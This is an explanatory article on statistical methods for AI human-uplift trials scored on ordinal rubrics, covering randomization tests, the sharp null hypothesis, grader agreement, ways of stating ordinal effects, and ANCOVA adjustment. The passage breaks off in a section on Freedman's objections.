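# Randomization tests as a robustness check in AI uplift trials scored on ordinal rubrics

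## What uplift trials measure and what random assignment provides

A human uplift trial is an experiment that measures how access to an AI model changes people's performance on a task, compared with how the same people would perform without it. This change is called uplift. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, set everyone the same task and compare the results. Each group is called an arm of the trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), for example, both arms could search the internet, and one arm could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

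Organizations use the word "uplift" in different ways. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, found that a paper from RAND, a US research institute, uses it for any increase in human performance from AI access, while the UK government's AI Security Institute uses it for the help that a model might give to people with harmful aims. OpenAI has used it for the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call the term a misnomer because it implies a gain that some trials do not find. Uplift as defined above can be zero or negative.

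### Who runs these trials, and why the results matter

Paskov's team, led from RAND, interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025. Seven worked at independent research institutions, six at universities, and one each at a government body, an AI company and another kind of organization. They discussed 16 studies, 15 of them randomized trials with at least two arms. The smallest study had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000, but the median was 110 and only three had more than 1,000. Biology and biological risk was the most common subject, with six studies. Seven of the 16 studies aimed, at least in part, to find out whether a model could help an attacker do serious harm.

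Most of the studies recruited participants through partner organizations, social media or direct outreach. This produces a convenience sample, meaning people whom the researchers could reach and who were willing to take part. The interviews were also a limited sample. The team contacted 53 experts, and only one person from industry agreed to talk, so the interviews probably leave out much of what AI developers do in-house.

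Developers run such trials. Anthropic lists two among the risk evaluations in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. In mid-2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, also Anthropic, with such a trial. Governments fund them too. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the UK institute commissioned. The institute has also piloted a trial on everyday office tasks, described in AISI's *AI and the future of work*.

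Researchers run uplift trials mainly because cheaper tests no longer settle how much a model helps its users. Developers could once point to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, on which their models did worse than human experts. Models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, according to a researcher who helped run one of the largest laboratory trials and wrote about it for the evaluation organization METR (2026). But a high benchmark score does not show whether a beginner could do something with the model that they could not do alone. The researcher's trial, which tested this directly, recruited 153 novices, cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year.

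Regulation adds a second reason. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, lists human uplift studies among its examples of model evaluation methods. Developers that sign the code commit to going ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. An uplift trial can therefore inform a decision on whether to put a model on the market. A trial of median size with two equal arms compares groups of about 55 people each.

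### Scoring work on a rubric

Some tasks have an obvious result, such as a program that runs or fails to run. For many others, graders need a rubric. Suppose that each participant has to write a lab protocol for measuring the vitamin C in orange juice, and a grader scores it from 0 to 4:

- 0: nothing usable
- 1: a suitable method, with most of the steps missing
- 2: all the steps in the right order, without quantities
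- 3: steps and quantities, but no calibration against a sample of known strength
- 4: a protocol that another person could follow to a trustworthy number

These scores are ordered but not necessarily equally spaced. Getting from 1 to 2 may take ten minutes with a textbook, but getting from 3 to 4 requires knowing that an uncalibrated reading is of very little use, which a beginner may never discover. For someone who needs the measurement, the last step may be the only one that matters.

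A score of this kind is ordinal, which means that the scores have an order but the steps between them may differ in size. Averaging these scores treats every step as the same size, so ten people who move from 1 to 2 raise an arm's average as much as ten people who move from 3 to 4. Whether that is acceptable depends on the trial's purpose.

### Potential outcomes and the draw

Nobody can observe uplift directly for a single participant, because someone who has written the protocol with the model cannot go back and write it for the first time without it. Researchers usually handle this with the potential outcomes framework, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman first set out in 1923 for agricultural experiments. In this framework, every participant has two scores from the start: Y(1), the score they would get with the model, and Y(0), the score they would get without it. The model's effect on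 that participant is Y(1) − Y(0).

Here are four imaginary participants with both scores filled in:

| Participant | Without the model, Y(0) | With the model, Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Dev | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2.25 | +0.75 |

Researchers see only one score from each row of this table (the "Science Table" of *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (2018)). Suppose Ana and Dev receive the model and both score 3, while Ben and Chloe score 2 and 0 without it. The arms differ by 2 points, but the true average effect is only 0.75. Much of the 2-point difference arises because Dev, who would have scored 3 without the model, was assigned to the arm that received it.

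If participants had picked their own arms, this sort of error could consistently go in one direction. Perhaps confident people like Dev are also the ones who ask for the newest tools. A larger trial would then give a more precise estimate with the same error. Random assignment removes that choice. There are six ways to give the model to two people out of four, and a fair draw makes each equally likely. In the table, the six allocations produce differences of 2, 2, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, which average to the true effect of 0.75.

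Two of those six differences have the wrong sign, so a single randomized trial can still give the wrong answer. Randomization keeps the errors from systematically favoring one direction. It also gives every possible allocation a known probability, which is enough to justify a p-value.

### The p-value and the sharp null hypothesis

To judge how seriously to take the observed difference of 2 points, analysts usually start with a null hypothesis, a claim they provisionally accept to see how badly the data fit it. In a trial, this is usually some version of "the treatment does nothing." The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A large p-value does not show that the model is useless, since a small trial can easily miss a real effect.

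The sharp null hypothesis is the strictest version of the claim that the model does nothing. It states that the model changed no participant's score, so Y(1) = Y(0) for every person. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) explains that this hypothesis has the practical advantage of filling in every missing entry in the table. Ana scored 3 with the model, so under the sharp null she would also have scored 3 without it. With everyone else's missing scores filled in the same way, the analyst can work out exactly what each possible random assignment would have produced.

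If the model had no effect on anyone's score, the four participants would score 3, 2, 0 and 3 under any assignment. The six possible assignments would then give differences in mean score between the arms of 2, 1, 1, −1, −1 and −2. Only one is as large as the observed 2, so the p-value is 1 in 6, or about 0.17. Counting large differences in either direction makes it 1 in 3. With two people per arm, the p-value could not fall below 1 in 6, however much the model helped.

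The statistician Donald Rubin, who named the sharp null, later called this reasoning a "stochastic proof by contradiction," as *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) reports. The analyst assumes the hypothesis is true and calculates the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, which is the p-value. A small p-value means the data would be improbable under the hypothesis, whereas an ordinary proof by contradiction shows that the hypothesis leads to something impossible.

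A small p-value counts against the sharp null, the claim that the model changed nobody's score, but does not by itself show that the average effect differs from zero. If the model had raised Ana's score by one point, lowered Ben's by one and left the other two unchanged, the sharp null would be false even though the average effect was zero. The weak null hypothesis is that the average effect is zero, whatever happened to individuals, and it does not determine the missing entries in the table.

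### Two grounds for a p-value

Every p-value depends on a source of chance, and two are common. The first is a model of how scores vary in a population. The analyst treats the participants as random draws from a larger group and assumes a distribution for their scores, such as a bell curve with the same spread in both arms. The textbook t-test works this way. The second is the random procedure that assigned participants to arms. Here the analyst treats each participant's potential outcomes as fixed, and only who got the model is random.

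In *What is a randomization test?*, Zhang and Zhao (2023) show how much a p-value from a statistical model can differ from one based on random assignment. They reanalyzed part of a Melbourne hospital trial that withdrew weekend services from six wards, one at a time in random order, and recorded how long patients stayed. A linear model with normally distributed errors compared patients with and without the services and gave a p-value that rounded to 0.0000. Only the order of the wards was randomized, so Zhang and Zhao then computed the same difference for every possible order, which gave a p-value of 0.083.

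The gap arises because the linear model counted every patient as a separate piece of evidence, whereas the trial randomized only the order of six wards, which has 720 possibilities. The effect may still have been real, since the randomization test's p-value fell to 0.004 once the statistic allowed for differences between wards. But the near-certainty of the first result came from the linear model's assumptions, and the trial's design did not support it.

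The second ground goes back to Ronald Fisher, who in 1935 called randomization "the physical basis of the validity" of statistical tests. E. J. G. Pitman and B. L. Welch developed the idea within two years. Whether Fisher was first is open to doubt. Zhang and Zhao cite Patrick Onghena's argument that the chapter usually credited with inventing the randomization test did not adopt this view of chance.

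In uplift trials, an analyst who relies on the assignment procedure does not have to specify the population from which participants were sampled. It is hard to name a population from which 110 people, found through social media and partner organizations, are a random draw. It is harder still in misuse research, where the population of greatest interest consists of malicious actors. Paskov and colleagues point out that researchers cannot recruit such people and have to study stand-ins such as students or professionals. The researchers do carry out the random assignment themselves, so they should know exactly how it worked.

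A p-value justified by random assignment alone applies only to the people who took part in the trial. It is not evidence that the next 110 volunteers, let alone an attacker, would respond the same way. A population model appears to support a broader conclusion, but with a convenience sample it does so by assuming that the participants represent the population, which is the point in doubt.

### What makes a second analysis a robustness check

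Kelly and colleagues distinguish three ways of checking a result. Running the same analysis on the same data tests reproducibility, running a different analysis on the same data tests robustness, and collecting new data to answer the same question tests replicability. They cite evidence from the social and behavioral sciences that only about a third of reanalyses closely match the original results, so the choice of analysis can affect a result considerably.

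A robustness check is most informative when the second analysis rests on different assumptions from the first. The first analysis in an uplift trial usually compares mean scores, using regression to adjust for differences that existed before the trial (analysis of covariance, or ANCOVA). Its textbook p-value relies on a model of how scores vary, whereas a randomization test relies on the procedure used to assign participants to arms. Both analyses use the same participants, graders and rubric, so a flaw in any of these affects both results, as does secret use of AI in the control arm.

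Within that limit, comparing the two analyses is useful whether or not they agree. If the regression gives a p-value of 0.01 and the randomization test gives 0.012, a reader who doubted that rubric scores follow a bell curve has much less reason to blame that assumption for the result. If the randomization test gives 0.12 instead, the difference needs explaining. A few extreme scores may account for the regression's low p-value, or the regression may have ignored how the researchers formed the arms, as the linear model did with the Melbourne wards. The two analyses may also be testing different hypotheses, one about the average effect and the other about every individual score.

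## Turning a rubric into an outcome and stating the effect to be tested

The regression and the randomization test both need one number per participant, but graders rarely produce one directly. They mark several parts of each piece of work, and two or more graders may mark the same work, so the researchers need a rule for combining the marks. That rule determines what "doing better with the model" means in the trial, so neither analysis can correct for a bad rule.

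### From marks to one number

Take the vitamin C protocol again, but suppose that graders now mark five parts of it separately. Each part gets 2 if it is right, 1 if it is roughly right and 0 if it is missing or bad enough to ruin the measurement. Here are four invented participants:

| Participant | Method | Steps | Quantities | Calibration | Calculation | Sum | Critical failures | Parts before first failure |
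|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| Femi | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Grace | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Hugo | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 4 |

Eva comes first on the summed score and Femi comes last. But Femi wrote the only protocol without a critical failure and so comes first on the other two measures. If Eva and Grace had worked with the model and Femi and Hugo without it, the model arm would be 1.5 points ahead on the sum, but it would have one more critical failure per person and get through two fewer parts.

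A sum lets strength in one part make up for failure in another, which suits a trial of general skill. Counting critical failures makes more sense if a single error ruins the result. Scoring the furthest step reached suits work done in a fixed order, although it gives Eva no credit for a sound calculation after the missing calibration. Researchers can also ask graders to choose a single ordered category, such as "unusable", "usable after an expert corrects it" or "usable as written". This is probably closest to what a decision-maker wants to know, but it doesn't show how the grader weighed the parts and yields only three values.

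*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* scored the same novices in several ways, and the choice of outcome changed whether the model appeared to help. The primary outcome was completion of all three core tasks, which 5.2% of the model arm and 6.6% of the internet-only arm achieved. Each task also had an intermediate milestone, which a larger share of the model arm reached on all but one task. The study also split four tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The model arm was ahead at 21 of the 22, and a regression on the furthest step reached put the probability that the model helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Those 21 steps are not independent evidence, since anyone who completes a late step has already completed the earlier ones.

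Kelly and colleagues advise researchers to name one primary outcome and register the scoring criteria before the trial, and to report both versions if the criteria have to change. The biology team changed one success threshold after the study ended, but before any analyst knew who had been in which arm. A change of this kind leaves a randomization test valid. Under the sharp null, the pooled scores would be the same whatever the allocation, so a rule chosen from pooled, unlabeled data cannot favor an arm. Trying several rules after unblinding and reporting the most striking result invalidates the p-value unless the analysis corrects for this selection.

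*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, and that outcomes should describe how a model changes people's behavior. One reason it gives is that nobody currently needs a single go/no-go answer from these trials. That reason is harder to accept when a developer uses a trial to decide whether to release a model, though a detailed description of behavior would help there too.

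A rubric can also consistently measure the wrong thing. Paskov and colleagues list as a threat to validity outcome measures that cover only some of the relevant routes to a goal. For instance, a vitamin C rubric built around one textbook method might give 0 to a sound protocol that uses another. Kelly and colleagues warn of the opposite error, in which a model raises scores by making the writing fluent or long without improving the substance.

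### Graders and how well they agree

Graders should not know which arm a piece of work came from. Kelly and colleagues recommend removing metadata, shuffling the order and using graders who have no other role in the study. In the biology trial, two coordinators collected the samples and mixed them across arms before assessment, so that graders could not infer the arm from timing. Written work is harder to disguise because a model's phrasing and formatting may remain in the participant's answer. Researchers can ask graders to guess the arm for each piece and check whether they are right more often than chance would predict.

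The simplest measure of agreement is the share of work to which two graders give the same mark, but this can flatter them. Suppose each grader gives 0 to 90% of the protocols and 1 to the rest. Even if they marked at random, they would agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these graders agree on 88% of protocols, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or only 0.33. For ordered scores, weighted kappa counts a near miss as partial agreement. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it can handle any number of graders and missing marks. The intraclass correlation (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in marks comes from real differences between pieces of work, rather than from differences between graders and random error. Kelly and colleagues suggest setting a minimum in advance,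 such as an ICC above 0.70.

A single overall agreement figure can hide disagreement concentrated at one score level. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026), two people reviewed 282 tutoring chats and said whether they accepted an automated grader's scores on a scale from 1 to 5. They disagreed most about chats with a score of 2, possibly because the rubric's description of that level depended on whether a student had "added" something to an answer. A pilot that reports agreement for each score level can reveal a vague description like this in time to rewrite it.

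Averaging over graders reduces random error. If a single grader's reliability is r, the reliability of the average of k comparable graders is kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). A single-grader ICC of 0.70 rises to about 0.82 with two graders and 0.88 with three. But averaging assumes that the rubric's levels are equally spaced, since marks of 0 and 4 have the same average as two marks of 2. Using the median of three graders' marks avoids this assumption.

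Language models now do some of this marking. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities of Large Language Models*, found in preliminary work that an automated grader matched human experts when it applied their rubrics to models' answers. They wanted a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions, and said that how rubrics should handle the order of steps was still an open problem. Detailed rubrics make automated marking easier. The randomized study in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) gave its automated grader a list of valid arguments, so marking mostly meant checking whether each one appeared in the essay.

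A grader who always gives one point too many correlates perfectly with one who is right, so a high correlation with human marks does not show that a grader is accurate. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) therefore compared its automated judge with each human rater on average error and an ICC as well as on correlation. When researchers subtract one arm's average from the other's, a grader's excess cancels out only if it is the same in both arms.

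*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) gives some idea of the size of the risk. On a five-point scale, its automated judge scored work that people produced with GPT models 0.33 points higher than human raters did, and work produced with Claude models 0.15 points higher. The 0.18-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but the gap could be wider in an uplift trial, where one arm's text may come partly from a model and the other's should not. Hiding the arm labels from an automated judge does not remove its preference for a model's style.

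### What an adjudicator does to the score

Many trials use two graders and call in an adjudicator only when the two disagree. This saves money, because most work needs only two readings. Suppose each grader marks a borderline protocol correctly 80% of the time and otherwise marks it one level too high or one level too low, with equal probability. If the graders err independently, they agree on the right mark in 64% of cases, agree on the same wrong mark in 2% and disagree in 34%. If an equally accurate adjudicator settles the disagreements, the final score is right about 91% of the time.

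Adjudicating only the scores on which two graders disagree leaves more error in some scores than in others. Nobody checks the cases in which both graders made the same mistake, and a strict adjudicator lowers only the disputed scores, which will often be in the middle of the scale. The amount of error left in a score therefore depends on the quality of the work, which conflicts with the textbook regression assumption that errors have the same spread for everyone. Researchers should also calculate agreement from the two original marks, since the adjudicated scores no longer contain any disagreement.

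None of this invalidates a randomization test if all the graders, including the adjudicator, are blind. Under the sharp null, each participant would have earned the same marks in either arm. The same protocols would have gone to the adjudicator and received the same verdicts, so the final scores would be identical under every possible allocation. The test requires only this, however the marks are converted into scores. A tired grader adds noise, but the noise is unrelated to who received the model.

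The argument fails if any part of the marking depends on the arm. For example, one grader might mark all the work from the model arm, or a coordinator who knows the allocation might send only that arm's surprising results for a third reading. Even blinded graders can be influenced by style as well as substance. If the model makes protocols more fluent and graders reward fluency, the model has a real effect on scores. A small p-value would then be sound evidence of that effect, but it could mislead a reader about skill.

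### Why ordinal outcomes need their own definitions

The individual effect Y(1) − Y(0) depends on the spacing of the levels, as a mean does. Volfovsky, Airoldi and Rubin (2015), in *Causal inference for ordinal outcomes*, therefore argue that an average of such effects has no meaning for ordinal outcomes. Lu, Ding and Dasgupta (2015), in *Treatment effects on ordinal outcomes*, ask what it would mean to average "high school" and "Ph.D." and to compare the result with the average of "bachelor" and "master".

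A common approach is to assume a continuous skill behind the rubric, with cut-points that divide it into levels, and to define the effect on that hidden scale. Volfovsky and colleagues object that the data cannot determine the scale's units, so an effect and another five times as large can describe exactly the same observed scores. They prefer to define effects on the rubric's own levels, for example as the typical score with the AI model among people who would have scored 1 without it. Estimating this requires extra assumptions, because nobody observes both scores for the same person.

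The sharp null hypothesis, that the model changed nobody's score, means the same thing whether or not the rubric's levels are evenly spaced. The meaning of a one-point increase for everyone does depend on the spacing, and such an increase is impossible for someone already at the top level.

### Four ways to state the effect

A trial still needs to say how much the model helped, and several measures are available. Suppose 100 people write the protocol, 50 in each arm, and graders use the original scale from 0 to 4:

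| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| With the model | 5 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 5 |

The **difference in the share reaching a threshold** j is

Δⱼ = P(Y(1) ≥ j) − P(Y(0) ≥ j)

Here it is +10 percentage points for a score of at least 1, +20 for at least 2, +10 for at least 3 and −10 for a score of 4. This measure requires no assumption about the spacing between scores, but it captures only changes that cross the chosen threshold.

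The **difference in means** is 2.1 − 1.8 = 0.3. Mandel and Rodan (2026), in *Bounding Causal Effects for Ordinal Outcomes Under Positive Dependence*, note that it is a weighted sum of the threshold differences. If sⱼ is the number of points given to level j,

difference in means = Σ (sⱼ − sⱼ₋₁) Δⱼ, summed over j = 1 to 4

If the steps are equal, every weight is 1 and the difference is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.3. If the last step, the calibration that makes the reading trustworthy, is worth four times as much as each of the others, the difference is zero, and if it is worth five times as much, the model lowers the average score. Experts may disagree on such weights. Mandel and Rodan cite work that found substantial variation in the values researchers attach to the levels of the modified Rankin scale, a standard measure of disability after a stroke.

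The **probability of superiority** is the chance that a random participant with the model outscores a random one without it, counting ties as half. If pₖ and qₖ are the shares scoring k with and without the model,

probability of superiority = Σ pₖqₗ over all k > l, plus ½ Σ pₖqₖ

In the example, this measure is 0.575, where 0.5 would mean no advantage for either arm. It uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't depend on how many points each level is worth. But it implicitly weights the steps between levels by how many people are at each level. Moving a participant from 1 to 2 adds 0.25 to their chance of beating a random member of the control arm, while moving them from 3 to 4 adds only 0.15. If the last step matters most, this measure gives it too little weight.

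The **common odds ratio** compares the odds of reaching a threshold in the two arms:

ORⱼ = [P(Y(1) ≥ j) / P(Y(1) < j)] ÷ [P(Y(0) ≥ j) / P(Y(0) < j)]

A single odds ratio doesn't require assigning distances between levels, but it assumes that the ratio is the same at every threshold, as the proportional-odds model does. In the example the four ratios are 2.25, 2.33, 1.56 and 0.44, so any single figure would hide that fewer people reached the top level with the AI model. Lu and colleagues criticize the measure for this reason, and add that its causal meaning is unclear even when the AI model helps at every threshold.

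These four measures all compare groups, so 0.575 does not mean that 57.5% of people do better with the model. That claim depends on each person's scores both with and without the model, and no trial of this design observes both. Lu and colleagues derived the limits that the data place on such claims. If the shares in the example were exact, the proportion of people who would score higher with the model could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, and the proportion who would score lower anywhere from 10% to 60%. *Sharp bounds on the relative treatment effect for ordinal outcomes* (2019) gives similar limits for the proportion who gain minus the proportion who lose.

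Analysts sometimes raise the lower limit on the share of people who benefit by assuming that people who do well without the model also tend to do well with it. The usual shortcut is to calculate this limit as if the two scores were independent, but Mandel and Rodan found that even a strong form of the assumption does not justify doing so. In their counterexample, 14% of people benefit, which is below the supposed lower limit of 15.6%.

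*Construction of alternative hypotheses for randomization tests with ordinal outcomes* (2015), also by Lu, Ding and Dasgupta, gives an extreme case. On a three-level scale, a treatment could change every person's score and still leave a third of people at each level. The sharp null would be false for every person, but comparing the two arms' scores would show no systematic difference.

### The dispute over means

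Researchers have argued for decades about whether to average ordinal scores. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) surveyed every article in three psychology journals that mentioned the term "Likert", a common type of rating scale. All the articles that analyzed ordinal data treated the scores as evenly spaced measurements. The paper then took the hidden continuous scale as the truth and demonstrated three kinds of error: false alarms, where the averages differ but the underlying means are equal; misses, where the averages are equal but the underlying means differ; and inversions, where the averages are in the opposite order to the underlying means.

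A difference in spread between the arms can cause a false alarm. Suppose that skill in both arms follows a bell curve centered on 0, and that a participant needs a skill of more than 1, 2, 3 or 4 to earn that many points. With a standard deviation of 1, the average score is about 0.18. With a standard deviation of 2, it is about 0.56. The wider spread pushes more people over the first few thresholds, while the people it pushes down already scored 0 and cannot score lower. A model that helped some novices and confused others to the same degree would therefore appear to raise performance.

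Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several ordinal items does not solve the problem, and they recommend models built for ordered categories. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) accept their argument and provide a tutorial on fitting such models.

Some researchers find ordinary methods acceptable for ordinal data. *Ordinal Models Likert Scale Data* (2019) lists Carifio and Perla, Norman, and Harpe among them, although its author prefers ordinal models. Jones (2021) cites work from 1983 for the view that linear regression loses little once an item has five or more levels, but also cites later demonstrations of serious error. For summed scores, Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom argue in *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy* that different ways of building a test often give similar results, and that plain sums and percentiles are easier for test users to understand.

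Whether a mean is appropriate depends largely on what it is supposed to represent. If an uplift trial awards one point for each of 20 checklist items, "the model added 1.4 points on average" is a true statement about points and doesn't assume a hidden scale. The errors Liddell and Kruschke describe arise when someone reads it as a statement about underlying skill. This defense of the mean is much weaker for a single mark from 0 to 4 than for a 20-item sum.

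In the false alarm described above, the model widens the spread of scores, so it has changed somebody's score and a randomization test is correct to reject the sharp null. The test keeps its false positive rate whether or not the levels are evenly spaced. Misses and inversions can still occur with any method of computing the p-value, because a difference in means can be zero or have the wrong sign for the question being studied.

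Using ranks instead of means does not solve the problem either. *Ordinal data, metadata, and models* (2021) explains that ordinal data, rank tests and ordinal models are separate things. In *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022) think the argument over means and ranks misses a more basic question, which is whether one group does at least as well as the other at every threshold (stochastic dominance). In their invented survey, college students report being sad more often than Marines whether the groups are compared by means or by ranks, yet 30% of the Marines and only 20% of the students are always sad. The vitamin C trial has the same pattern. When the differences at the thresholds have different signs, a single number cannot summarize the effect, and the researchers should report the difference at every threshold.

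### Coarse scales, floors and ceilings

A rubric records a change in performance only if the change moves a participant to a different level. A participant who would score 0 in either arm shows no effect, even if the model took them from knowing nothing to nearly having a workable method. A participant who would score 4, the top level, without the model cannot score higher with it. The sharp null can therefore be true of the scores even when the model changed what participants could do. In a misuse trial, a rubric that is too hard or too easy may miss the help a model gave and make the model look harmless.

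The biology trial had a floor effect, with fewer than 7% of participants in each arm completing the core tasks. Its team had planned for 18.8% in the control arm and 40.4% in the model arm, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed expected 12% and 27%. The team later calculated that with so few completions, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had run pilot tests, which Kelly and colleagues recommend as a check for floors and ceilings, but still underestimated the difficulty. The milestones were of limited help because they came late in each task and could not separate people who had made a good start from people who had made none.

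A formula that the statistician John Whitehead published in 1993 gives a rough price for a coarse scale. To detect a given common odds ratio, the number of participants needed is proportional to

1 / (1 − Σ pₖ³)

where pₖ is now the share of all participants, across both arms, at level k. Five equally filled levels give 1 / 0.96. Merging them into three equal groups raises the required number by about 8%, and merging them into two raises it by 28%. A floor costs far more. If 90% of participants score 0 and the rest spread evenly over the other four levels, the trial needs about three and a half times as many people as it would with five equally filled levels. Adding more levels at the top would hardly help, whereas splitting the bottom level would. Few levels also mean many ties, which limit the p-values that a randomization test can produce.

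Merging levels is sometimes right even though it loses precision. If a protocol is useful only with a proper calibration, the share of participants who score 4 measures the relevant outcome directly, and a finer scale adds precision only about differences that do not matter. But the researchers have to choose the cutoff before they see the results by arm. In the invented trial, the model has a 20-point advantage with a cutoff at 2 and a 10-point disadvantage with a cutoff at 4. Publishing the count at every level in each arm, as in the table above, takes one line per arm and lets readers choose the cutoff that suits their own question.

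## Fitting the primary analysis with ANCOVA or ordinal regression

The simplest analysis subtracts one arm's average score from the other's. Random assignment makes that difference correct on average, but in a small trial the stronger participants can easily land in the same arm. Most trials therefore measure a baseline characteristic of each participant and adjust for it with regression. ANCOVA makes this adjustment with linear regression. Ordinal regression makes it without assuming that the rubric's levels are evenly spaced.

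### The ANCOVA equation

Suppose that everyone in the vitamin C trial first writes a short protocol, without AI, for measuring the acidity of vinegar. Graders score this pre-test from 0 to 4 as well. The ANCOVA equation is

Yᵢ = α + γZᵢ + βXᵢ + εᵢ

- Yᵢ is participant i's final score.
- Zᵢ is 1 if the participant had the AI model and 0 if not.
- Xᵢ is the pre-test score, also called the baseline or covariate.
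- α is the expected final score of someone who scored 0 on the pre-test and had no AI model.
- β is how many extra points on the final task go with each extra pre-test point, among people in the same arm.
- γ is the difference between people in different arms who had the same pre-test score. This is the estimate of uplift.
- εᵢ is everything else that moves the score, such as luck, tiredness and grading error.

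Software chooses the α, β and γ that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. For γ, this gives

γ̂ = (Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀) − β̂(X̄₁ − X̄₀)

where the bars are arm averages and the hats mark estimates. If the model arm finishes 0.5 points ahead but was already 0.4 points ahead on the pre-test, and β̂ is 0.5, the adjusted estimate is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

To get the p-value, the analyst divides γ̂ by its standard error and compares the result with a t distribution with N − 3 degrees of freedom, for N participants and one baseline. If the researchers randomized separately within sites or levels of experience, each stratum gets its own α, as in the clinical trial version in *An Empirical Comparison of Parametric and Permutation Tests for Regression Analysis* (Ottoboni, Lewis and Salmaso, 2017).

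### How much precision a baseline buys

Let σ² be the variance of the final scores within an arm and n the number of people per arm. The unadjusted difference in averages has a variance of 2σ²/n. If the pre-test has a correlation of r with the final score, a straight line through the pre-test accounts for a share r² of σ². Only the rest can still push the arms apart by chance, so the variance falls to roughly

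2σ²(1 − r²)/n

The table compares this with another common approach, subtracting each person's pre-test score from their final score and analyzing the change. Subtracting fixes β at 1 regardless of the data. If both scores have the same spread, it also multiplies the variance by 2(1 − r).

| Correlation r | Variance with ANCOVA | Standard error with ANCOVA | 55 people per arm are worth | Variance with change scores |
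|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 95% | 60 per arm | 140% |
| 0.6 | 64% | 80% | 86 per arm | 80% |

(Percentages are relative to the unadjusted comparison.)

Adjusting for a baseline that is weakly correlated with the outcome adds little precision, and using it to compute change scores reduces precision. The gain from adjustment grows with the square of the correlation, so one good baseline helps more than several poor ones. Van Lancker, Bretz and Dukes (2023), in *The Use of Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, cite simulated COVID-19 trials in which adjustment cut the required sample size by 4% to 18%, and a simulation based on a stroke trial in which it cut the sample size by more than 20%.

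### Baselines that uplift trials can measure

Kelly and colleagues recommend measuring AI literacy and domain expertise before randomization, and list domain knowledge tests as one way to screen participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations of chemical and biological risk, recommends describing participants' education and previous experience in the field. All of these could be covariates in the regression, along with scores from a short pre-test on a similar task.

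Self-reported experience may predict little about the outcome. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports odds ratios of 1.02 for prior biology experience and 1.05 for prior use of language models, where 1 means no association. Adjusting for a baseline like this would have added almost no precision. However, the confidence intervals ran from about 0.7 to 1.5, and the participants were novices attempting very hard tasks, so experience might matter more in a trial with a wider mix of people.

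A pre-test is probably the better covariate. Lin (2013), in *Agnostic notes on regression adjustments to experimental data*, cites a review of eight social experiments. In that review, baseline covariates explained more than 30% of the outcome variance (r above about 0.55) only when the outcome was achievement test scores or medical costs and the covariates included an earlier measurement of that outcome. The pre-test has to be easy enough for scores to vary, because it can't predict the outcome if everyone scores 0.

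Free text could also supply a baseline covariate. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment on whether open access increases citations to scientific papers. A language model compared pairs of abstracts on expected citations and on qualities such as creativity, and the number of times it chose each paper served as the baseline. In one setting, this improved precision as much as adding nearly 50% more papers would have. An uplift trial could use applicants' written accounts of their experience in the same way, although nobody knows whether those accounts would predict a rubric score as well as abstracts predict citations.

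Researchers must collect the baseline, whatever it is, before assignment. Hours worked and confidence halfway through the task are poor covariates because the AI model can change both, and adjusting for them would then remove part of the effect the trial is meant to measure.

### Freedman's objections

The precision formula above assumes that the regression equation is correct. The statistician David Freedman instead treated random assignment as the only source of chance. His approach has no random error term, does not require scores to follow a straight line, and allows that the AI model may help some people more than others. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) quotes Freedman as writing that "randomization does not justify the assumptions behind the OLS model" (OLS is ordinary least squares).

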